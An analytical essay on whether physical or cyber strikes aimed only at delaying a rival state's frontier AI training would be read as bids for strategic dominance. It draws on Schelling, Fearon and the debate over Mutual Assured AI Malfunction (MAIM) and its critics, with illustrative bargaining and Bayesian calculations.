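# Why strikes meant only to slow AI progress may be read as bids for dominance

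## What a strike to slow AI progress would be, and why its aim is in doubt

A delaying strike is a physical or cyber attack on a rival state's artificial intelligence (AI) programme whose only aim is to delay the rival's most advanced AI systems. The target can see the damage but not the aim behind it, so it may conclude that the attacker is making a bid for dominance, meaning an attempt to secure a lasting advantage that the target could not reverse. A government that believes this has reason to hit back much harder than the damage alone would justify.

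### Training runs and what states fear from them

AI models are made in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of text, images and practice tasks, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The processing power this takes is called compute. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). A frontier training run is one near the largest size anyone has attempted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knew of in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so 100,000 of them would need nearly five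 months for a run of that size. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, so developers cannot simply train for longer instead of buying more chips.

So the chips are concentrated in a few very large data centres. According to Epoch AI's figures, a site that Anthropic and Amazon use at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. By November 2026 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A strike is thinkable only because of this concentration. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rivals can watch and sabotage each other's projects as long as frontier training needs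 many thousands of advanced chips, which could change.

Governments fear where the runs may lead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if AI takes over the research that produces better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

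The first state to develop highly advanced AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals and keep that position. It is quite uncertain whether such an advantage is possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below disastrous levels, which against a nuclear power requires meeting a set of demanding technical conditions. But they also think that fear of the advantage could be enough to start a war, since a government may act on the possibility long before anyone knows whether the advantage is achievable.

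### From espionage to bombs

A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI progress could target the chips, the factories that make them, the data centres that house them, the supply of power and cooling, or the software, which includes the training code, the data and the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues list the options in order of escalation, starting with espionage. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Then come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks to be unnecessary in most cases and argue that the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace, in a deterrence regime they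 call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

States have already bombed data centres. Iran hit several in the Gulf in March 2026, and Russia and Ukraine have hit each other's. In the public record, no state has clearly done so to slow AI progress. The nearest case is Ukraine's campaign of October 2026, when drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and then one that the bank Sberbank was building. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) treats the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. President Zelensky gave the same reason, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). But Rivera's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers Disrupt Russia's Digital Core* (2026) reports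 that Kyiv described the strikes as a calculated effort to dismantle Russian AI infrastructure and raise the economic cost of the war. Retaliation looks like the better explanation, because one article on a minor news site is weak evidence for the other.

The damage to Russian AI was substantial either way. Fire and smoke probably damaged all three Yandex supercomputers badly, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The delay might be much shorter for a state with a good supply of chips, because the largest AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Russia was already well behind the United States and China, so the strikes hardly affected the global race. Officials in Moscow could not have told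 from the destruction whether Kyiv wanted revenge, economic damage or a slower Russian AI industry.

### One attack, three aims

Suppose a state destroys its rival's largest training cluster. It may want to delay the rival, perhaps by two years, to build defences or let safety research catch up, and expect the rival to resume afterwards. It may want the rival to accept terms, such as inspections or a limit on training runs, and intend the strike as a warning of what will follow if the rival keeps refusing. Or it may want to stay ahead for good, and reach superintelligence while the rival is still rebuilding. The state could use the same weapons, hit the same target and make the same public statement in all three cases.

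Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped nuclear strategy, described the general problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or destroys something without needing the victim's cooperation. Coercion uses pain, or the threat of it, to persuade the victim to comply. In the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that the difference is "as often in the intent as in the instrument". He gives the example of Verdun, which was brute force if the German army meant to remove French infantry as a military obstacle, but coercion if it meant to make the loss of sons and husbands unbearable to France. He adds that an attacker's motives can be mixed, and that even the attacker may be confused about them.

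Under this division, a strike to extract terms is coercion, while strikes to gain time or lasting superiority are both brute force. The last two differ in how long the attacker intends the effect to last and what it will do in the meantime. No one can learn either by inspecting the damage, because both are facts about the future.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances." The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well keep coming or shoot first.

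Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from starting something, and he can see the promise being kept every day that he holds off and is not attacked. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent act, and the assurance that comes with these is much weaker. An opponent told to "go back" may not know how far. If he retreats a mile, he has to believe that he will not be told to retreat another, and only a long record of kept promises could show him that in advance. The attacker may also be tempted to revise its aims partway through, because campaigns bring surprises. Making an opponent stop something he is already doing raises much the same problems, and this is what a strike on an active AI programme would try to do. The rival also could not comply all at once, because it would have to keep refraining from large training runs. Schelling thought that demands for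 sustained good behaviour need a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the punishment.

An attacker that strikes only to delay AI progress still needs to assure the target that its aims are limited. Destroying chips gains time whether or not the target agrees, but the attacker also depends on the target choosing not to escalate. That choice makes sense for the target only if accepting the loss leaves it safer than fighting would. An attacker that acted covertly is badly placed to give this assurance, because it cannot explain the limited purpose of an operation it denies.

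### The commitment problem and preventive war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why promises may not prevent war. War is costly, so some settlement always exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational states may fail to reach it because each hides its strength or resolve from the other. They may also fail because of a commitment problem, in which a state would later gain by breaking its promise and no authority above states can enforce it.

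Preventive war, in which a state attacks now because its rival is about to grow stronger, is Fearon's leading example. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the argument in a compact form. Two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. Either can start a war, whose winner takes the whole stream, less a fraction *d* that the fighting destroys. The rising state would win today with probability *p*, and from the next period on with probability *p* + Δ. To avoid a war today it can let the declining state have everything for the current period. From the next period, though, it will settle for nothing less than what a war would then bring it, (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), and any earlier promise to accept less is worthless. If both states care enough about the long run, the declining state does better to fight at once whenever

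Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the odds of victory is enough. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, since Δ would have to exceed 1. That is some comfort where both sides have nuclear weapons and expect to use them, and less where leaders hope to keep the fighting small. (The model treats war as a lottery that one side wins outright, which a raid on a data centre is not, so the numbers illustrate the logic and predict nothing.)

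In Fearon's account, both states know all the facts, including each other's motives, and neither is especially greedy. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when the growth of Russian military power alarmed German leaders. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans, but such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fearon doesn't claim that this problem alone caused the First World War, only that it probably made Germany more willing to risk war. It seems sensible to treat the mechanism the same way here, as something that raises the danger.

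A state close to building superintelligence is an extreme case of a rising state. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to this case and concludes that commitment problems especially create a significant risk of war before anyone finishes building superintelligence. The leading state may sincerely promise not to exploit its power, but its rival cannot be sure the promise will hold afterwards and may decide to strike while it can.

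### The same problem in reverse

If the strike succeeds, the target's programme stops while the attacker's continues. The attacker is now the state about to gain power, and its claim that it only wanted time has become a promise about how it will behave once it is stronger. The target is now in the declining state's position, and the reasoning that justified the strike also supports the target acting before the gap widens, by hitting the attacker's data centres or otherwise escalating.

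Being sincere would not remove this doubt. Patell and Guest, who ask how the United States might reassure rivals about its own AI lead, point out that a state's behavior today is little evidence of how it will behave once other states can barely constrain it. Leaders are also replaced, and those who stay change their aims. Both problems apply at least as strongly to a state that has just used force.

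Something similar may have happened in 1939. Stalin asked Finland for tiny islands that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to commit himself to demanding nothing more may have helped cause a war that both sides wanted to avoid. If so, it made little difference whether his demand really was limited.

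The strength of the reverse problem depends on how much power the strike shifts. Powell also studies bargaining over things that confer power, such as a mountain pass, where conceding today weakens a state's bargaining position tomorrow. If concessions are small and shift the odds gradually, the states reach a series of settlements and avoid war. Fighting becomes certain only when a single concession shifts the odds by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as before. A target that tolerates a strike is also conceding power. Losing six months of ordinary progress might fall well under the threshold, but losing six months just before the attacker's AI begins to improve itself might not.

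Fearon accepts that a rising state can reduce its rival's reason to attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, as European powers once did when they allowed one another compensating gains in territory. A state that has just struck could in principle do the same with its own AI programme. But the target has to judge the attacker's aim early, from the wreckage, the attacker's statements and whatever it can observe of the attacker's training runs. Analysts of AI and war disagree about what in this evidence would let the target tell a strike for time from a strike for terms or a bid for dominance.

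## The view that sabotage will be understood as self-defence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM in March 2025, are the most optimistic that a target will recognise that the sabotage has limited aims. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published that September, argues that a state trying to build superintelligence alone is the aggressor even if it never uses force, and that a rival that sabotages the attempt is defending itself. A target that shared this view would have little reason to mistake the sabotage for a bid for dominance.

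### Why sabotage might count as self-defence

The argument starts from survival. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and Hendrycks and Khoja think this speed would matter more than any particular weapon. The state might even find a way round nuclear deterrence. Its promises would be no help: Russia, they write, would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. The state might also lose control of what it had built, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. (Much of this assumes that a small lead can grow very quickly once AI does the research.)

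If all that is right, sabotage takes away a rival's chance to dominate but leaves its territory, armed forces and government intact. When researchers at RAND, an American think tank, called such threats coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". The same rule would apply to every state. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, proponents of MAIM expect the United States to threaten cyberattacks if China comes close to a monopoly, and expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to do much the same if the United States does. Hendrycks and Khoja also want the threats to be temporary. They hope to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

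### How a target could recognise limited aims

The proponents want states to announce their escalation ladder in peacetime, from espionage up to wider hostilities, so that a target can see the limits of an attack. A target that knows the ladder can tell how serious an attack is and what would come next, and has a chance to stop before things get worse.

States would also tie their threats to especially dangerous activities, mainly fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion". The target would then know what to avoid and could keep training and selling ordinary models.

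Small attacks would come before large ones. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said the deterrent should be "minimally escalatory". He suggested that an attacker could disable the power plant that supplies a data centre instead of firing missiles at the data centre. If the plant also supplies a city, the attack hurts many other people, so states would build their data centres in remote places. Hendrycks compared this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, which meant aiming weapons at military bases instead of cities.

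Verification would let each side check what the other is doing, for instance by confirming where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. States would also avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks cited as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another inspect their territory from the air.

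Some of these measures would give the target better evidence of the attacker's aims than others. Remote siting and attacks on power plants keep the damage small, but a state seeking dominance would want that too, since it gains nothing from killing civilians. The link to automated research is more informative, because the target then knows how to make the attacks stop. Mutual vulnerability probably helps the most. If both sides leave their projects open to inspection and sabotage, a target that loses a cluster can still wreck the attacker's if the attacker races ahead, so it has less need to trust what the attacker says about its aims.

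### Small attacks as messages

Hendrycks and Khoja think that in the worst case, where states have not agreed on any line before the first attack, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." Delaney gives the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate about deterrence and artificial superintelligence (ASI). China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage rather than nuclear attacks on American power supplies, and the United States could learn China's limits from the early attacks while there was still time to negotiate.

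Suppose an American company hands its research over to AI, and a week later China covertly corrupts the company's next training run. Washington might infer from the timing that China was objecting to the handover, but only if it notices the attack, works out who was responsible and connects it to the right activity. Covert sabotage makes all of this hard, because a corrupted training run can look like a software bug. The company may also have opened a new data centre and signed a military contract that month, and China could have been objecting to any of the three. Even if Washington identifies the right one, it learns only what China won't tolerate, and still doesn't know what China will do with the time it has gained.

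David Abecassis reports in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that war-game players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides continued their projects, but more slowly. Abecassis admits that the sample is limited, but it suggests that small attacks need not start a war and that a target can tolerate them without changing course.

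The risk of misunderstanding grows as attacks escalate. Delaney notes that China apparently can't launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. An attack meant as the next measured step could look, for half an hour, like the start of a nuclear war.

The attacker can also misread the target. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its programme and refuses to negotiate despite the early attacks, other states will have "ample confirmation" of the rival's belligerent intentions. But a state that only wanted to protect itself would also harden its data centres after an attack.

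### Attribution and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and the victim can almost certainly hit back. AI development has no such obvious moment of attack. Attackers who use AI could imitate another country's methods, and sabotage may fail because a developer can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere.

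Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution. States would disrupt a project because they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, and a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back whoever the saboteur is. This seems right about deterrence, but it fits badly with the claim that early attacks are messages. A target that doesn't know who attacked it can't ask what the attacker wants, or judge whether the attacker's own AI programme looks like a bid for dominance. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that physical strikes, at least, are attributable. Physical strikes would therefore send the clearest message, but they are also the most dangerous kind of attack.

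Wildeford and Delaney also think the target country could deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American threats as evidence for the other side. They say that nobody knows how bad a cyberattack would have to be to trigger retaliation, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid, so a vague threshold can deter. But if the threat protects the grid, it presumably also protects the power plant beside an American data centre, which was Hendrycks's example of a mild target.

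### Missing red lines

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three concern the red line, the point at which the threatened response follows. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line. Its rival must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

Abecassis doubts that a ban on fully automated research would be enough. AI speeds up research gradually, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended, and developers can add further abilities after training. Some people also think the whole process could happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond.

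Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it, and it may need the inspections to tell. To get them, he thinks, the state would have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and the rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

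Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. If those projections are wrong, inspections could support earlier thresholds with wider margins. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, but see no need for a precise one, because laws that demand "reasonable" behaviour still constrain people and governments can clarify the details through regular talks. They answer the circularity less directly, by saying that states can start with espionage. Hendrycks said in the Frazier interview that one undiscovered flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would let China see nearly everything at the leading American companies.

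A vague red line may be enough for deterrence, since a cautious government will stay well away from it, but it is much less useful for explaining a strike afterwards. A government that didn't know it had crossed a line has only the attacker's word that the line existed, and it cannot tell how far it must pull back to be safe.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay an AI project without stopping it, and notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. Delay alone might not deter a state that believes its survival is at stake, so the attacker would have to threaten things beyond the AI programme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival determined to race, because preparing for sabotage uses up the rival's money and time, and because the threats lead it to use less risky methods. They may well be right, but an attacker that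 moved on to targets outside AI would find it much harder to claim that it was only defending itself against superintelligence.

### Poor observability

Even if states agreed on a line, each would have to know when its rival was crossing it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold thinks governments will often get this wrong. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a strong model developed for considerably less than frontier models cost in the United States. Progress may also come in bursts, and the work is spread over many laboratories, with the Chinese ones probably harder to infiltrate. Spying could itself raise tensions, because a state that monitors its rival's progress this way can also steal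 the secrets it needs to get ahead.

Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is rushing to build superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. Two governments that fear this kind of mistake may each decide to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would frighten states into rash attacks with or without MAIM, and argue that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would make mistakes rarer. This is a fair defence of MAIM against having no plan at all, but it does not address how a state struck by mistake would interpret the attack. In Arnold's example, China would know that it had only been building a cloud service, so the American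 claim of self-defence would look like a pretext, and an honest error would be hard to tell from a bid for dominance.

### One estimate of whether it would work

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and assigns a probability to each. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, though he thinks the same logic could apply to other pairs of rivals.

The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. Delaney puts the probability of this premise at about 70%. China will watch American progress closely, but many influential people there doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon.

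The next condition is that China acts on that fear with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney puts the probability of this at about 60%. He finds the strategic logic strong, but thinks such attacks may be psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin.

Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war, which is also given about a 60% chance. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to limit its own programme in return. But hawks in Washington might win the argument, or the work might continue in underground data centres.

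The second and third figures are conditional on the earlier premises holding, so the chance that all three premises hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The chance that China causes a serious delay and the United States refuses to back down is about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). In that case, the US response might be anything from better protecting its data centres to going to war.

These are one analyst's judgements, and other people's differ a lot. One commenter on Delaney's original posting was 90% confident that China would be worried enough to sabotage American AI. This commenter put the chance of low-level sabotage at perhaps 95%, direct strikes at perhaps 20%, and a milder version of the whole argument at about 60%. Another reader thought 70% was too high for the first premise because senior party officials would find the idea of disempowerment by AI too outlandish. None of the three premises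 requires the United States to believe that the sabotage was defensive. The United States could back down out of fear while still convinced that China wanted to dominate it.

### What the target would have to believe

A target can understand sabotage as self-defence only if it knows that its own programme looks like a bid for dominance. Governments don't seem to think this way yet. Hendrycks said in the March 2025 interview that China was not talking in these terms, and Mazarr found in his early 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither China nor the United States seemed to be. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people see AI training as a normal, legitimate activity and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable.

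Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a government that sees superintelligence as decisive may want to protect its own project. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as sanctions if anyone attacks its AI infrastructure. It classes such attacks as hostile acts, along with the theft of model weights. This is only a proposal, but if the United States adopted it, it would be preparing to punish sabotage, with no exception for saboteurs who claim self-defence.

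The target must also accept the attacker's description of the strike, and the argument for MAIM gives it reason not to. If Russia can't trust American promises about a future superintelligence, it has no better reason to trust an American promise that an attack on its data centres was only meant to preserve the balance, especially while American training runs continue. The proponents' best answer is mutual vulnerability, which works only if the target can still cripple the attacker's programme after the strike.

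## The view that a strike will be taken as a bid for dominance

Several critics of MAIM expect a strike to cause the escalation that MAIM's proponents hope to prevent. Most write about arms races and deterrence in general, and say little about how a target would interpret a strike. But their arguments give the target good reasons to assume that the attacker seeks dominance, and simple arithmetic suggests that the target might escalate even if it thought the attacker's aims were probably limited.

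### Strikes on poor evidence

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), the RAND researchers who called MAIM's threats coercive in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, worried mainly that nobody could tell when a rival's AI programme had become dangerous. Governments would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government in that position might strike by mistake, as in Arnold's example of the cloud computing service, and the target would probably conclude that the attacker wanted to get ahead.

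Rehman and colleagues also argued that halting AI development would hurt a state about as much as being attacked, since it loses the programme either way. They meant this as an objection to deterrence, but it also bears on assurance. If the target must either abandon its programme or lose it in an attack, it has little reason to see the attacker's aims as limited.

Mazarr, restating the critique in 2026, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. On this view, an attack large enough to stop a national AI programme would start a major war whatever its purpose. This objection applies less to a strike meant only to delay, because the largest training runs depend on a few sites. But Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it, so a target whose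 programme was damaged but still working after a smaller strike would have a reason to hurry.

He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when neither side could gain by striking first because retaliation was certain. Under MAIM, states would keep the peace by constantly threatening to strike first.

Mazarr himself doubts that superintelligence would bring sudden dominance. He expects it to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one state complete power over another. A target that agreed with him would find a strike much less frightening. But he warns that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will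 gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A target with this expectation will fear a strike even if the expectation is wrong.

### The target inherits the attacker's fear

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence make a race extremely dangerous. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. If so, Chinese and Russian leaders would reasonably see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their states' existence. They might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, and might expect to keep the war small by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

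Public statements add to the fear. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and that this might lead to an "eternal 1991". (The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States without a rival.) A government that had read this would probably be more skeptical if an American official said a strike was only meant to gain time.

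According to Katzke and Futerman, a nuclear-armed rival would hold off from attacking only if it doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, doesn't know how close the project is, or thinks it has a good chance of winning the race itself. They apply this to the attacker's decision, but it applies equally to the target of a strike. Suppose the United States destroys China's main training clusters and continues its own runs. Chinese leaders learn from the strike how much Washington thinks is at stake. They are probably already watching American progress closely. And if they had been holding back because they expected to catch up, they no longer have that reason.

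So a strike can turn a patient rival into the kind of state that Katzke and Futerman expect will attack. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. A successful strike would quickly put its target in that position. A war game is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but this result is consistent with the argument.

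### Slowing a rival is part of racing

A state that wants to win a race to AGI has reason to speed itself up and to slow its competitors down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, and includes both tactics in its account. A state that destroys its rival's clusters while it keeps training its own models does what a racer would do. The target can't conclude that the attacker is racing, since a frightened state with no wish to dominate might do the same, but the strike gives the target no evidence that the attacker isn't racing.

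Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count mutual deterrence as racing, because it slows both sides. This suggests that the target should look at what the attacker does with its own programme. Delaney similarly thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

A strike could also start a race. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models openly. They warned that if one state starts to race, its opponent may decide that it has to race too. Bombing a data centre would be far more convincing than a speech about winning. If the target then launched a crash programme to protect itself, the attacker would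 see that as proof that it was right to strike.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in its logic. They borrow a warning from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. An attacker might carefully explain its red lines to Chinese diplomats, but the people who decide whether to retaliate might never have heard of them or never have believed them.

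Of these critics, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are the least hostile to MAIM. They say they cannot tell whether deterrence or an AGI race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they think deterrence deserves more study as a way to gain time.

### Two sincere claims of self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the RAND critique mistakes self-defence for aggression. This is a reasonable moral position, but it helps the target interpret a strike only if both governments agree on which of them was seeking dominance.

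Suppose American and Chinese companies are both close to automating AI research, and each government says it needs the technology to protect itself from the other. The United States strikes first, and its officials sincerely believe that China was a few months from an irreversible advantage. Chinese officials know that their companies were doing the same work as the American ones, and that only the American companies can now continue. By the reasoning behind MAIM, China may sabotage the American projects to restore the balance. Both governments would truthfully say they were defending themselves, but neither would have reason to believe the other.

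A state that is far behind can more believably claim self-defence. If Russia sabotaged an American training run, few people in Washington would conclude that Russia was about to reach superintelligence first. Fear of being dominated would be a more plausible motive. A leading state that attacks the runner-up would find self-defence much harder to argue, because the strike widens its lead whatever its intentions. Nearly level rivals would also have difficulty, since even a short delay could decide which of them is ahead.

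Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. The United States kept its own nuclear weapons throughout, so the comparison would do little to persuade an Iranian, or a Chinese official thinking about AI, that the attacker only wanted a balance of power.

A race to superintelligence would probably make governments suspicious with or without MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. But an attacker that struck only to cause delay would still have to persuade a suspicious target that it meant to stop.

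### What a single strike reveals

The target has some opinion of the attacker's aims before a strike. The strike should change that opinion only to the extent that a state seeking dominance is more likely to strike than a state that wants only delay. An example with invented numbers shows how small the change may be.

Suppose the target thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival seeks dominance and a 70% chance that it wants only delay. It thinks a rival seeking dominance would strike with probability 0.8, and one that wants only delay would strike with probability 0.6. After a strike, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the attacker seeks dominance as

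(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%.

Out of 100 such rivals, 30 would seek dominance, and 24 of those would strike. The other 70 would want only delay, and 42 of those would strike. So 24 of the 66 attackers would be seeking dominance. The strike raises the target's estimate of the chance that the attacker seeks dominance from 30 percent to only about 36 percent, and the target should still think the attacker probably wants only delay.

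The result depends on how often a state with limited aims would strike. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. If every state would strike regardless of its aims, the target's estimate that the attacker seeks dominance would stay at 30% after a strike. But if a state that wanted only delay would strike with probability 0.1, because its leaders thought bombing data centres was outrageous, the estimate would rise to 77%.

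Today's norms are probably closer to the second case, at least for missiles and bombs. Covert cyberattacks are common enough that they may reveal much less. If norms change as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, and governments come to accept sabotage as an ordinary defensive measure, a strike will become weaker evidence of a bid for dominance. This is a real point in favour of their proposal, although it would only bring the target back to whatever it believed before. (Later strikes would be further evidence, and might change the estimate a good deal more.)

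The target's prior beliefs may therefore matter more than the strike. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests, and Chinese leaders are well aware of this. If their prior belief were 60% instead of 30%, the same strike would raise it to 67%.

### Why a low probability may be enough

A target that puts the chance of a bid for dominance at 36% may still escalate, because wrongly trusting the attacker could do far more harm than wrongly escalating. Escalating against an attacker that wanted only delay would cause an avoidable conflict, while trusting one that seeks dominance could permanently end the target's independence.

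Suppose, again only for illustration, that wrongly trusting costs ten times as much as wrongly escalating. If *p* is the probability that the attacker seeks dominance, the target does better to escalate when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 36% the target is far above the cut-off, even though it thinks the attacker's aims are probably limited. With the same strike probabilities as before, it would have had to start below about 7% to stay under the cut-off afterwards.

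But the target started at 30%, already well above 9%. If the cut-off had been that low all along, the target would have attacked its rival before any strike. Misplaced trust was probably less dangerous while the target had a strong AI programme of its own, because it could hope to match whatever its rival built. If the two mistakes had been about equally harmful then, the cut-off would have been about 50%, and a target at 30% would not have attacked. The strike hardly changes what the target believes about its rival, but it may make misplaced trust much more dangerous. An attacker that concentrates on explaining its motives may therefore be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

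Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about trust between rivals. They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both states score 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one of them races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then the better choice when

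10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

or whenever *q* is above one in nine. A state would hold back even if it thought that its rival was 85% likely to race.

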